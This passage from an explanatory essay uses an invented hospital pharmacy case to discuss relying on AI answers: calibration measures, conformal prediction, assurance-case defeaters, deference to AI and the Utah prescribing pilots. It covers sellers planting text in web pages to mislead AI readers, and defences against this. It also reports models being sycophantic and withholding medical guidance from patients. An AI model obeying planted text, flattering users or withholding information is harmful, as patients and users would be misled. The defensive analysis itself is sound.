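q > a/G.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a seller spends 50 adding text to a page that 10,000 AI systems read, and earns 20 from each system it misleads. The text pays for itself if it misleads more than 0.025 per cent of them. Even the 0.2 per cent success rate of a single attempt against Claude Opus 5 would be eight times that. Attacks on people usually require more effort for each victim, which is one reason the comparison with painted mules may understate the risk to a model that reads the open web.

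### Mapping who controls the inputs

The hospital should begin by listing everything the model reads and everyone who can write to it. For the extended version of the pharmacy's model, the list might look like this:

| Input | Who can write to it | What they could gain | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug names from the hospital's list | A few hospital staff | Little | Restrict and log changes to the list |
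| Drug database | Its publisher, or an intruder | Usually little, but one false entry affects every customer | Compare a sample of entries with the handbook |
| Letter that a patient brings | The patient, or a forger | A drug the pharmacist would otherwise withhold | Confirm with the doctor who supposedly wrote it |
| Seller's web page | The seller | Sales | Remove it, or check every answer that uses it |

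Removing an input is the surest remedy when the task doesn't need it, but some tasks require inputs that attackers can control. Vandenburgh gives the example of software that detects automated accounts on social media, which has to read posts written by the people it is meant to catch. The software itself has to withstand attacks, because nobody can keep the attackers away from its inputs.

The next step is to limit what an output can trigger. Anthropic points out that browser agents can click, download and fill in forms, all of which an attacker can exploit. The pharmacy's model needs none of these abilities. If it can only return "interaction" or "no interaction", a successful attack can produce a wrong answer but can't send patients' records to anyone or order a drug. Where a system does need to act, the hospital can use one control to screen incoming text and another to block dangerous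 actions, as Anthropic does in its browser products.

When an attacker would profit from manipulating an AI system's answer, someone should check that answer against a source the attacker can't edit. A second model that reads the same web page might be fooled by the same text, so a pharmacist, for example, should check the answer in a handbook.

If all the tampering in the opening example is in the 4 per cent of answers that draw on sellers' pages, she can check only those. For every 1,000 answers, checking none costs about 7,450 in undetected errors, and checking all costs 5,000. Checking only the 40 that use a seller's page costs 200, and ordinary errors in the other 960 cost 2,400, for a total of 2,600. The saving depends on the software recording which answers used a seller's page, and on the hospital having identified everyone with a reason to tamper.

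## Miscalibration

A pharmacist who checks only the answers that draw on sellers' web pages is using an answer's source to decide where an error is likely. She could use the model's confidence in the same way if its low-confidence answers are wrong more often. A model that gives a percentage with each answer is calibrated if 80 per cent of the answers it marks "80%" are right, and likewise for every other percentage it gives.

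Calibration is different from accuracy. A model that is right 70% of the time and always gives 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help anyone tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A second model with the same accuracy might give 100% confidence for every right answer and 0% for every wrong one. It is also perfectly calibrated, and a user could discard exactly the wrong answers. The two models differ in discrimination, which testers can measure by using AUC to compare the confidence of right and wrong answers. The AUC is 0.5 for the first model and 1 for the second.

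### Two measures and a worked example

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort N answers into bands by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each band, and average the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) · |c_b − a_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in band b, c_b their average confidence and a_b the share that are right. The Brier score needs no bands. It is the average of (q − y)² over all answers, where q is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both.

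Here are 200 invented answers:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Gap | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 80 | 10 points too high | 0.17 |
| 60% | 100 | 70 | 10 points too low | 0.22 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.10. In the top row, 80 answers contribute (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 each and 20 contribute (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 each, for an average of 0.17. The Brier score for all 200 answers is 0.195.

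If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term on the right is the penalty for miscalibration, and it is zero only when the stated confidence equals the true probability. The second term depends on how uncertain the answer is. A low Brier score therefore requires both calibration and answers that are clearly right or clearly wrong. The model that always states "70%" has an ECE of zero but a Brier score of 0.21.

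Wide bands can hide miscalibration. If testers put all 200 answers into one band from 50 to 100 per cent, average confidence and accuracy are both 75 per cent, and the ECE falls to zero. Very narrow bands can show miscalibration that isn't there, because each holds few answers. If a band holds ten answers, all given at 95 per cent confidence, the closest its accuracy can come is 90 or 100 per cent, so it shows a gap of at least five points even when calibration is perfect.

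A low ECE may also be too high for the task. If a model assigns 99 per cent confidence to every answer and is right 97 per cent of the time, its ECE is only 0.02, but its 3 per cent error rate is three times the pharmacy's limit.

### Where a model's confidence comes from

A language model generates text in small pieces called tokens and computes a probability for each possible next token. When the answer is a single word, the probability of that word can serve as the model's confidence. This is harder with longer answers, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing but have separate probabilities. Testers can instead show the model its answer, ask whether it is true, and read the probability of the token "true". Users of many commercial models can't access these probabilities.

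A user can ask a model to state its confidence as a percentage. But the percentage is generated text, as *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) points out, and may reflect how people express confidence more than how often the model is right. Another option is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree.

Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, compared these methods on 99 trivia questions. The percentage each model stated with its answer had an AUC of 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5. Agreement with three further answers did much worse, at 0.765 and 0.790. All three further answers repeated four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. With so few errors, the exact figures are uncertain.

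A system's confidence in an answer also depends on how the request for that confidence is worded. When Meyer and colleagues reworded the request without changing its meaning, confidence crossed a threshold of 80 per cent for between 4 and 9 per cent of the same answers. A hospital that uses confidence to decide what to check should therefore set one exact wording in its specification.

### What post-training changes

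Chuan Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that neural networks that classify images can be overconfident. In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found that language models carry useful information about which questions they can answer, and Stephanie Lin and colleagues trained a model to put its uncertainty into words. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after post-training, the later training that turns a model into a helpful assistant. The same year, Katherine Tian and colleagues found that the percentages such assistants stated were better calibrated than their token probabilities, though other researchers found the stated percentages too high. Also in 2023, Corso and colleagues found calibration largely independent of the other properties they measured.

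In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation of why pretraining produces calibration. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. Suppose the largest group holds 70 per cent of a model's samples, but such answers are right only 60 per cent of the time. The model could predict its training text better by making those answers less likely, and pretraining tends to find such easy improvements. In more than 650 evaluations, nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered directly.

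The explanation holds only if the model can predict its answer before it starts writing. A model that reasons step by step often can't, because the reasoning determines the answer. Pretrained models that reasoned about mathematics were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it was often only slightly more common than the others.

Post-training can remove the pressure towards calibration, since it often rewards a model for pleasing people or being right rather than for predicting text. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models before and after post-training. Accuracy rose by a few points, but the average expected calibration error rose from about 0.06 to 0.19, and to 0.22 when the models answered in the usual chat format. The kind of post-training probably matters.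 Nakkiran and colleagues found that, in one family of models, calibration stayed fairly good after training on example answers but became much worse after training on people's preferences between answers.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that models' stated confidence in an answer was 18 percentage points higher on average when the conversation presented the answer as the model's own than when it presented the same answer as the user's. Presenting the answer as the user's before asking for a confidence percentage reduced the calibration error without retraining.

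*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes the decline to developers, who optimise for the scores they measure and seldom measure calibration.

### How well calibrated recent models are

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on six sets of questions. The models stated an average confidence of 88 per cent and were right 79 per cent of the time, but they were overconfident on some tasks and underconfident on others. In one set, they guessed a person's age at death and stated the probability that the guess was close enough. When the guess had to be within one year, average confidence was 34.2 per cent and the true probability was 9.6 per cent. When it had to be within 20 years, the figures were 80.5 and 92.0 per cent. Confidence changed too little as the task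 became harder, a pattern that psychologists also find in people. A model may therefore be overconfident on a pharmacy's difficult questions even if its supplier measured good calibration on easy exam questions.

Differences between models are large. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, some deliberately unanswerable. Someone who guessed at random among the four options and always stated 25 per cent confidence would have a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both with 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access scored 0.105. Five models did worse than the random guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest, came last with 0.367.

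A newer model's forecasts about its own research were much too optimistic. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometry that it rated itself at least 50 per cent likely to settle. For the 87 conjectures in the main analysis, its average forecast was 61.7 per cent, but it settled only nine, or 10.3 per cent. The ECE was 0.513. Forecasts this badly calibrated can still rank cases usefully: the AUC was 0.714, and the model settled 4 of the 17 conjectures that it had rated at 75 per cent or higher, compared with 5 of the other 70. These results are little evidence about its confidence in drug interactions, because forecasting a success is a different task from judging a finished answer, and the model had chosen the problems partly because it was optimistic about them.

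### Training that rewards calibrated confidence

Developers can also train models to state better percentages. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer and a confidence q, then rewarded it with

y − (q − y)²,

where y is again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². The model does best by stating q = p, which leaves p², and by choosing the answer with the highest p. Honest confidence therefore costs nothing in accuracy.

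They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions for which they had sometimes removed the relevant paragraphs, then tested it on that task and on six other sets of questions:

| Training | Accuracy, same task | ECE, same task | Accuracy, other tasks | ECE, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
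| Reward for right answers and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The pretrained model's high ECE doesn't contradict Nakkiran and colleagues' result, because they measured agreement between samples, while Damani and colleagues measured stated percentages. The new reward almost eliminated calibration error on the training task and halved it on unfamiliar tasks, but the remaining average gap of 21 points is far too large for a pharmacy that needs to distinguish 99 per cent from 97.

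A reward for calibration also has to include correctness. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that when researchers rewarded a small model only for its Brier score, its ECE fell to 0.005 and its accuracy to zero, because a model can get a nearly perfect Brier score by giving wrong answers with almost no confidence in them.

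### Using confidence to decide what to check

Confidence is useful to the pharmacist because it can tell her when to check. Suppose that before the test of 1,000 "no interaction" answers, the hospital chose a threshold for high confidence. These are the invented results:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Wrong | Error rate | Cost of relying | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 700 | 4 | 0.6% | 2,000 | 3,500 |
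| Lower | 300 | 26 | 8.7% | 13,000 | 1,500 |
| All | 1,000 | 30 | 3% | 15,000 | 5,000 |

Relying on every answer costs 15,000 and checking every answer costs 5,000. If the pharmacist relies on the 700 and checks the 300, she pays 2,000 for undetected errors and 1,500 for checks, or 3,500 in total. This policy, called selective reliance, is the cheapest of the three even though the model as a whole fails the 1 per cent limit.

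Overconfidence can take this option away. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes small models that state nearly maximum confidence more than 90 per cent of the time, whether or not they are right. If the pharmacy's model did the same, the 30 errors would be scattered among answers that all looked equally safe. If she still checked 300 answers, chosen at random, she would catch about nine errors and miss 21. The total cost would be 12,000, so she would do better to check everything.

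Evidence of such overconfidence is an undercutting defeater for the inference from "99%" to "very probably right". The average error rate may still be low, but she can no longer manage the errors case by case. If the percentages are too high but still rank the answers by how likely they are to be right, she has lost less, because she can find a threshold that works by testing instead of taking the percentages at face value.

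Underconfidence wastes time instead. If the model gave high confidence to only 100 of the 1,000 answers, and all 100 were right, she would check the other 900 at a cost of 4,500. That saves little compared with checking everything, and she might start to ignore the low percentages.

The policy also assumes that the four errors are typical. Relying on the 700 answers is cheaper than checking them as long as fewer than seven, or 1 per cent, are wrong. But a test that finds four errors needs 913 cases to show that the error rate is below 1 per cent, so the hospital should mark more high-confidence answers before it stops checking them.

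### What readers infer

Even a well-calibrated model can mislead people if its wording doesn't convey its confidence. Readers take a statement without hedges as a confident one, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025).

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared how well people's judgments and models' token probabilities distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Each of 301 participants read 40 answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, with the models' explanations but not the token probabilities, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The token probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.59 to 0.60 for participants who read ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made participants more confident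 but no better at spotting errors.

The gap narrowed when an explanation's opening words, "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", matched the model's confidence. The researchers estimated this by selecting the responses where the two matched. Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, probably because they knew too little to correct the model. A warning is more useful to someone who can check the answer, such as a pharmacist with a handbook.

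People can also learn to correct for a miscalibrated system. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) reports an experiment in which 200 participants judged whether an AI was right from its stated confidence alone. With an overconfident AI, their judgements improved from 55 to 87 per cent correct over 50 trials. When high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong, 44 per cent of participants failed to learn the pattern. Participants found out immediately whether each judgement was correct, and the AI was wrong half the time. By contrast, a pharmacist who reads 50 answers from a model with a 3 per cent error rate will see one or two errors on average, and may never find out about them.

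Without such feedback, people's reliance on a system can grow faster than the evidence warrants because they have seen nothing go wrong. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) calls this "calibration debt". The hospital can have its software apply the tested threshold and display "check this pair" instead of a percentage, so that pharmacists don't each have to make the correction themselves.

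### Recalibration and conformal prediction

The hospital can correct a model's percentages without retraining the model. The simplest method is to mark a sample of answers as right or wrong, group them by stated confidence, and replace each stated confidence with the share of answers in its group that were right. Another method, temperature scaling, divides the numbers from which the model computes its probabilities by a constant T, which engineers choose to fit marked answers. With two possible answers and T = 2, the new odds are the square root of the old odds, so a confidence of 99 per cent (odds of 99 to 1) becomes about 91 per cent (odds of about 10 to 1).

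Recalibration makes the percentages approximately right on average if the sample is large enough and new questions come from the same source. It can't create discrimination between right and wrong answers. If the model gives 99 per cent for every answer, recalibration changes every figure to 97 per cent, and the pharmacist still doesn't know which answers to check.

Conformal prediction has a more exact guarantee. Instead of a percentage, it gives a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. For the pharmacy, it works like this:

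1. Take n drug pairs with known answers. Score each by 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right answer, so that a high score means the model did badly.
2. Choose an acceptable failure rate α. Sort the scores and find the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With n = 999 and α = 1 per cent, this is the 990th smallest.
3. For a new pair, score both possible answers and keep each one whose score is no higher than that value.

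If the result is "no interaction" alone, the pharmacist can consider relying on it. If both answers remain, or neither does, she checks.

The set contains the right answer at least 99 per cent of the time, however badly calibrated the model is. The only assumption is that the new pair and the 999 old ones are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 1,000 is equally likely. The new pair's score is then equally likely to fall in any of the 1,000 positions, so it has at least a 99 per cent chance of being among the 990 smallest. A new ward or a change of model can break this assumption.

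The guarantee covers the average over all pairs, not just the answers she acts on. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 new pairs get both answers, a result that can't be wrong. The other 100 get a single answer, and ten of those can be wrong without the method missing its 1 per cent target. The hospital can get a more useful guarantee by taking its n pairs only from those known to be dangerous, of which it needs at least 99. On average, no more than 1 per cent of dangerous pairs will then get "no interaction" as their only answer. To find out how often a "no interaction" answer is wrong, the hospital still has to test those answers.

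### Calibration within groups

Confidence can be right on average and wrong for one kind of patient. Suppose the pharmacy's 1,000 answers divide like this, again with invented figures:

| Patients | High confidence | Wrong | Lower confidence | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With kidney disease | 40 | 3 | 60 | 9 |
| Without kidney disease | 660 | 1 | 240 | 17 |

High-confidence answers are right 99.4 per cent of the time overall but only 92.5 per cent for kidney patients. If the pharmacist also checks the 40 high-confidence answers for kidney patients, the 340 checks cost 1,700 and the one remaining error costs 500, which reduces the total from 3,500 to 2,200.

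Multicalibration requires confidence to be approximately right at every level within each of many groups, including overlapping ones such as kidney patients and people over 80. An algorithm can achieve this on a set of marked answers by repeatedly finding a group and a confidence level where the stated and actual rates differ by more than some tolerance, then moving the confidence to the actual rate. Each correction lowers the Brier score, which can't fall below zero, so the process must end.

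The result extends to new patients only if they resemble the marked cases and each group is large enough. The hospital also has to choose the groups, because no method can calibrate confidence within every possible group, including the one made up of only the wrong answers.

If the hospital chose kidney disease as a group before the test, even these small numbers are informative. With a true error rate of 1 per cent, three or more errors in 40 answers would occur less than 1 per cent of the time, so the pharmacist should check answers about kidney patients at every confidence level. For the other patients, one error in 660 high-confidence answers is enough to show that the error rate is below the limit, because a test with one error needs only 473 answers to show this.

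## Weighing the defeaters and deciding how far to rely

The hospital's findings about its model are mixed. The model's "no interaction" answers are wrong 3 per cent of the time, which is over the limit, but only four of the 700 high-confidence ones were wrong. Three of those four concerned kidney patients. Sellers can also edit some of the web pages the model reads. Because a single overall score would hide these differences, safety engineers write an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is good enough for a stated use.

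### The case for reliance and its defeaters

An assurance case has a claim, evidence for it, and an argument connecting the two. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) adds a systematic search for defeaters, both rebutting and undercutting, and a record of how the case deals with each one. Their standard is indefeasibility, which in practice means that the people responsible know of no credible information that would change the decision.

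Bloomfield and Rushby also want the argument to be deductive wherever possible, so that the claim must be true if the premises are. "The model passed our test, so it will do well tonight" becomes deductive only if we add premises, such as "tonight's questions resemble the test questions," which a critic can then attack directly.

Eliminative argumentation, a related method, builds confidence by removing reasons for doubt. As *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) describes it, each defeater states what the flaw is, where in the case it applies and why it is a problem. "AI makes mistakes" is too vague because it doesn't specify which step is in doubt. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends also recording how serious each defeater is, the assumptions behind it and the reason for any dismissal, so that a reviewer can reopen the matter if an assumption turns out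 to be wrong.

Suppose the hospital's claim is that a pharmacist may act on a high-confidence "no interaction" without a check. With invented details, the case might look like this:

| Step in the argument | Evidence | Defeater | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The marking is right | Two pharmacists worked out each answer without seeing the model's | The handbook may omit some interactions | Answered: they compared a sample with another source |
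| Tonight's questions resemble the test | The test used a random sample of real questions | Distribution shift: a few new drugs have arrived since | Residual doubt: pharmacists look those drugs up |
| Fewer than 1% of high-confidence answers are wrong | 4 errors in 700 | Miscalibration: the true rate could be 1.3% | Fatal until a larger test |
| That rate holds for this patient | The same test | Systematic bias: 3 of the 4 errors were among 40 kidney patients | Fatal for kidney patients |
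| Nobody has tampered with the inputs | Few staff can edit the drug list | Adversarial vulnerability: sellers can edit pages the model reads | Answered: the hospital removed the pages |
| The pharmacist follows the tested procedure | The software logs each answer | Hallucination: an invented study could persuade her to skip a check | Answered: the software hides the model's explanations |

A defeater is fatal to a claim if the claim cannot be accepted until the defeater is resolved. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) treats an unresolved defeater as a sign of where a case needs more evidence, not as proof that the case will fail. It also points out that some defeaters would be fatal to an argument that a system is incapable of harm but matter less when the case rests mainly on safeguards. Similarly, the errors in answers about kidney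 patients are fatal to relying on those answers unchecked, but not to a procedure in which a pharmacist checks them all.

An answer to one defeater can also create another. The hospital removed the sellers' pages after the test, so the tested system had information that the new one lacks. The hospital now needs to test the model without the pages. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says a safety case will gain claims and evidence as its developers deal with defeaters.

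Residual doubts are ones the hospital accepts because each is too small to change the decision, but several can add up. Suppose a test shows that the error rate is at most 0.7 per cent, and the hospital accepts two doubts that could each add 0.2 percentage points. With either doubt alone, the rate would stay below 1 per cent, but together they could raise it to 1.1. Many doubts have no such figure, and Bloomfield and Rushby deny that any single measurement can capture confidence in a case. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) explains that Bloomfield and Rushby look separately at the positive argument, the defeaters and the doubts that remain.

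Counting defeaters is a poor substitute for weighing them. A supplier could list and answer 20 trivial objections and seem to have a stronger case than a hospital that had answered two serious ones.

### What would answer each flaw

A defeater-defeater has to address the step that the original defeater attacked. For all five flaws, it is enough to show that the warning was mistaken, for example because it concerned a different version of the model. If the flaw is real, the hospital needs more specific evidence:

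| Flaw | Restores reliance | Does not restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Answers with invented citations turn out to be wrong no more often than the rest | The model's assurance that its source exists |
| Systematic bias | New cases from the affected group meet the limit | A good average over all patients |
| Distribution shift | A test on the new kind of case, or a calculation showing there are too few to matter | A larger test on the old kind |
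| Adversarial vulnerability | Nobody who would profit can write to the model's inputs | A low error rate on ordinary questions |
| Miscalibration | A fresh test of answers above the confidence threshold | Higher stated confidence |

The hospital also has to know whether evidence that the system lacks one flaw is evidence that it lacks the others. Corso and colleagues found that their five properties were largely independent, so a good result on one is little evidence about another. They noted that this fits the idea that training leaves modern networks underspecified, meaning that many different networks fit the same training data equally well but can differ in how they handle an attack or an unfamiliar input. Some techniques, such as training on more data and combining several models, did improve more than one property.

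Corso's team also averages the five properties into one reliability score from 0 to 1. A model that scored 1 on four properties and 0 on adversarial robustness would get 0.8, more than a model that scored 0.75 on all five. But the second model might well be the better choice for a system that reads sellers' web pages.

The study does not settle the matter for the pharmacy, because it did not measure hallucination or differences between groups. Different flaws can have the same cause. Grading that rewards guessing encourages both invented facts and overconfidence, and using the system in a new ward can both raise its error rate and change how often its high-confidence answers are correct. Finding one flaw is therefore a reason to look for others with the same cause, but the other tests are still needed if that flaw is absent.

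### Deferring to the model or weighing its answer

Suppose the pharmacist thinks a pair of drugs is dangerous but the model returns "no interaction". She could replace her judgement with the model's or weigh the two together. Philosophers have long debated the same choice about human experts. Linda Zagzebski defends preemption, the view that an authority's judgement should replace a layperson's own reasons.

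Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies this view to AI systems that are much better placed than their users to get the right answer. The main argument for preemption, the track-record argument, is that if a source is more reliable than you are, any compromise between its view and yours risks making you less accurate.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the pharmacist is right about 90 per cent of pairs from memory, the model is right about 97 per cent, and their errors are independent. They will disagree about 124 pairs in 1,000, and the model will be right about 97 of those. She gets 970 pairs right if she always defers to the model, but only 935 if she settles each disagreement by tossing a coin.

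The argument fails if she can tell which disagreements are exceptions. Suppose that in 20 of the 124 she has information the model wasn't given, such as a new blood test showing that the patient's kidneys have worsened, and that she is right in 16 of them. If she overrules the model only in those 20, she gains 16 right answers and loses four, for a total of 982.

The strongest objection Lange discusses is that even an excellent authority may not have considered everything the user knows. He thinks AI makes this problem worse, because people who see a system succeed so often may assume it has already taken their reasons into account.

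Jennifer Lackey also objects that people who have set aside their own reasons have no way to recognise a bad authority. Lange adds that AI systems show no hesitation or self-doubt that might put users on their guard. That is too strong, since models can state how confident they are, but an overconfident model gives users little warning.

The remaining objection is that users who rely on an AI system set aside their own reasons and may not get any from the system. A doctor who accepts an unexplained diagnosis has no reasoning to build on when the patient's condition changes. This matters less to a pharmacist who needs a single yes-or-no answer.

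Lange therefore treats an AI system's output as one reason among others. On his account, users should defer to a system that has earned authority unless one of four conditions holds:

- The question lies outside the domain in which someone has validated the system.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

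In most cases none of the conditions holds, so the user defers, just as they would under preemption. A defender of preemption could also accept the conditions about domain and bias, since a system that fails them is no longer an authority on the question. The main disagreement is over what users may do with their own evidence, and the example of the 20 pairs favours Lange as long as users are good at spotting exceptions.

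His conditions need some additions before a hospital could use them. Every system makes recurring errors, so the hospital has to set a tolerable error rate. The conditions also don't cover tampering well. A seller can alter a page and change the system's answer to a question within the tested domain, even if the model has no bias and nobody is present to disagree.

Lange suggests that users with new evidence could ask the system to reassess. The pharmacist should enter the new blood result but not her opinion of the pair, because a sycophantic system may simply agree with her.

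He also argues that his account protects expertise, because people have to stay alert for exceptions. The hospital can't take this for granted, because a pharmacist who stops looking up pairs may lose the knowledge she needs to notice that something is wrong. The answers she still has to check are therefore also useful practice.

### Whether accuracy can replace the right to inspect

Lange's conditions concern when a user should withhold deference, while Karnatak and colleagues ask what the system must provide. They argue that it must make its limits clear, let users inspect and contest its answers, and treat users and the people affected as credible sources of knowledge. They assume that it must also be accurate. They call the three conditions non-fungible, meaning that doing very well on one cannot compensate for falling short on another. On this view, even a highly accurate model does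 not warrant reliance if users cannot question it.

Their best evidence is IatroBench, a test of medical answers. In 22 scenarios, five models gave more complete guidance when the question seemed to come from a physician than when a patient asked about the same facts. In one case, a psychiatrist got detailed advice on reducing a drug dose safely, while the patient got a general referral. Every sentence of the referral may have been true, so an accuracy score would not reflect what the model left out. The patient could not tell whether the model lacked the information or was withholding it.

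The demand is less convincing for narrow tasks. People can't inspect the chemistry of a home pregnancy test or argue with its result, but they are justified in relying on it because others have tested it on many similar cases. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) treats access to a system's internal workings as one of several contributions to its reliability, and often an optional one.

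The pharmacy can contest the system's answers without inspecting its workings, however. The pharmacist can look a pair up in the handbook, and the hospital can audit the answers. This may be enough even for Karnatak and colleagues, who allow the threshold for each condition to vary with the context. In a task like this, accuracy can make up for a missing explanation, but not for the lack of any way to find and correct errors, because then nobody would know whether the system was still accurate. Patients also need a way to raise a problem, since they have no handbook and may be the first to notice harm.

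### Whether people withdraw reliance when they should

People often don't act on the defeaters they have, although everything above assumes they do. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. Kasneci and Kasneci cite four studies, published between 2021 and 2025, as showing that users often accept wrong AI recommendations and that explanations do not reliably fix this. People also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, which Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues described in 2015. After seeing an algorithm make small errors, people reject its advice even when it is better than their own judgement.

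A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues covered more than 100 studies of people working with AI. According to Ferrario and colleagues' summary, people with AI often did better than people alone, but on average they did not beat the better of the two working alone. Working together tended to reduce accuracy in prediction tasks and improve performance in creative ones. Showing people the AI's confidence or explanations did not reliably help. These experiments used older systems, so the size of the effect may have changed, but the results are no reason to assume that a person in charge will catch a model's errors.

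This makes it risky to leave each decision to a busy pharmacist. The hospital can set up the software to mark which answers need a check and stop her from continuing until she has recorded the handbook's answer. Kasneci and Kasneci similarly recommend that staff justify important decisions in their own words. The hospital can also run practice sessions with invented patients and some deliberately wrong answers. If pharmacists caught only half of these errors, the hospital would know not to count their review as a full check.

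Too many warnings can make users doubt a system's ability. Karnatak and colleagues describe AVA-AI, a research assistant that draws on World Bank reports. When it had about 50 reports, it declined 40 to 70 per cent of questions, and users took this to mean it was not very capable. After the collection grew to more than 4,000 reports, it declined fewer than 10 per cent, and users began to treat a refusal as information about the evidence. The pharmacy's software would flag 34 per cent of "no interaction" answers, so the hospital should explain to staff why it does so.

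Ferrario and colleagues draw a more hopeful lesson from the cases in which people and AI do work well together. A team achieves complementarity if its error is lower than that of either member alone:

L(team) < min{L(person), L(AI)},

where L is the average loss from errors. They argue that a history of complementarity is evidence that the team is a reliable process, and so helps to justify a patient or manager who relies on its results. It is neither necessary nor sufficient. No team can beat a perfect AI system, and two members who are each wrong 30 per cent of the time could achieve complementarity by being wrong together 25 per cent of the time.

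Whether the pharmacist and the model achieve complementarity depends on what L measures. If the pharmacist checks only the lower-confidence answers, the team misses four errors in 1,000 answers, compared with 30 for the model alone and none for a pharmacist who checks everything. There is therefore no complementarity if L counts errors. If L counts total cost, there is, because the team's 3,500 is less than either the pharmacist's 5,000 or the model's 15,000. Ferrario and colleagues allow either kind of measure and warn that a gain in accuracy may not be worth the time it takes. In the pharmacy, the team saves time, and the hospital has to decide whether that is worth the four missed errors.

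### The pharmacy's decision

The hospital should not rely on every "no interaction" answer, since 3 per cent of them are wrong. It may be able to rely on the high-confidence answers, which had four errors in 700, a rate of 0.6 per cent. But the 95 per cent upper bound on that rate is about 1.3 per cent, so the hospital has not yet shown that the rate is below 1 per cent.

At the measured error rate, relying on these answers costs 1,500 less than checking them. But four errors are too few to rule out a true rate of 1.3 per cent, at which relying on them would cost 1,050 more than checking and patients would bear the harm.

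The results suggest a narrower claim, that the system's high-confidence answers are reliable for patients without kidney disease. Only one of 660 such answers was wrong, and the upper bound on the error rate is about 0.7 per cent. If the hospital had named this group in advance, this evidence would be enough. But its specification covered all patients, and the pharmacist found the pattern by sorting the results afterwards, so it could be due to chance.

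So the hospital should write the narrower claim into the specification and run the model without the sellers' pages, checking its next 1,000 high-confidence answers for patients without kidney disease. The claim passes if at most four are wrong. A model with a true error rate of one in 660 would pass about 98 per cent of the time. About 2,640 of the 4,000 "no interaction" answers each month would qualify, so the test would take less than two weeks. If the measured rate is right, testing would cost about 4,200 more than relying on those answers straight away. That is reasonable for a decision that will affect thousands of patients, though a hospital with less at stake might choose not to pay it.

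Until then, the pharmacist should check every answer. If the model passes, she can dispense without a check when the answer has high confidence and the patient does not have kidney disease. She should still look up every other pair, and any pair with a drug that arrived after the test. The hospital should continue its audits and return to checking every answer if the stopping rule requires it or the supplier changes the model.

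### Utah's acne pilot

Utah is making a similar decision about a real system. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which AI prescribes acne treatments to adults. Physicians review its work in three stages (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*). For the next 500 patients, the system prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, physicians review a sample each week.

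An earlier Utah pilot lets a system from the company Doctronic renew existing prescriptions. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* explains that physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, then a random sample of about 10 per cent. Even a perfect record at these points would leave room for errors:

| Cases reviewed | Upper bound with no errors | Upper bound with one error |
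|---|---|---|
| 100 (acne, first stage) | 3.0% | 4.7% |
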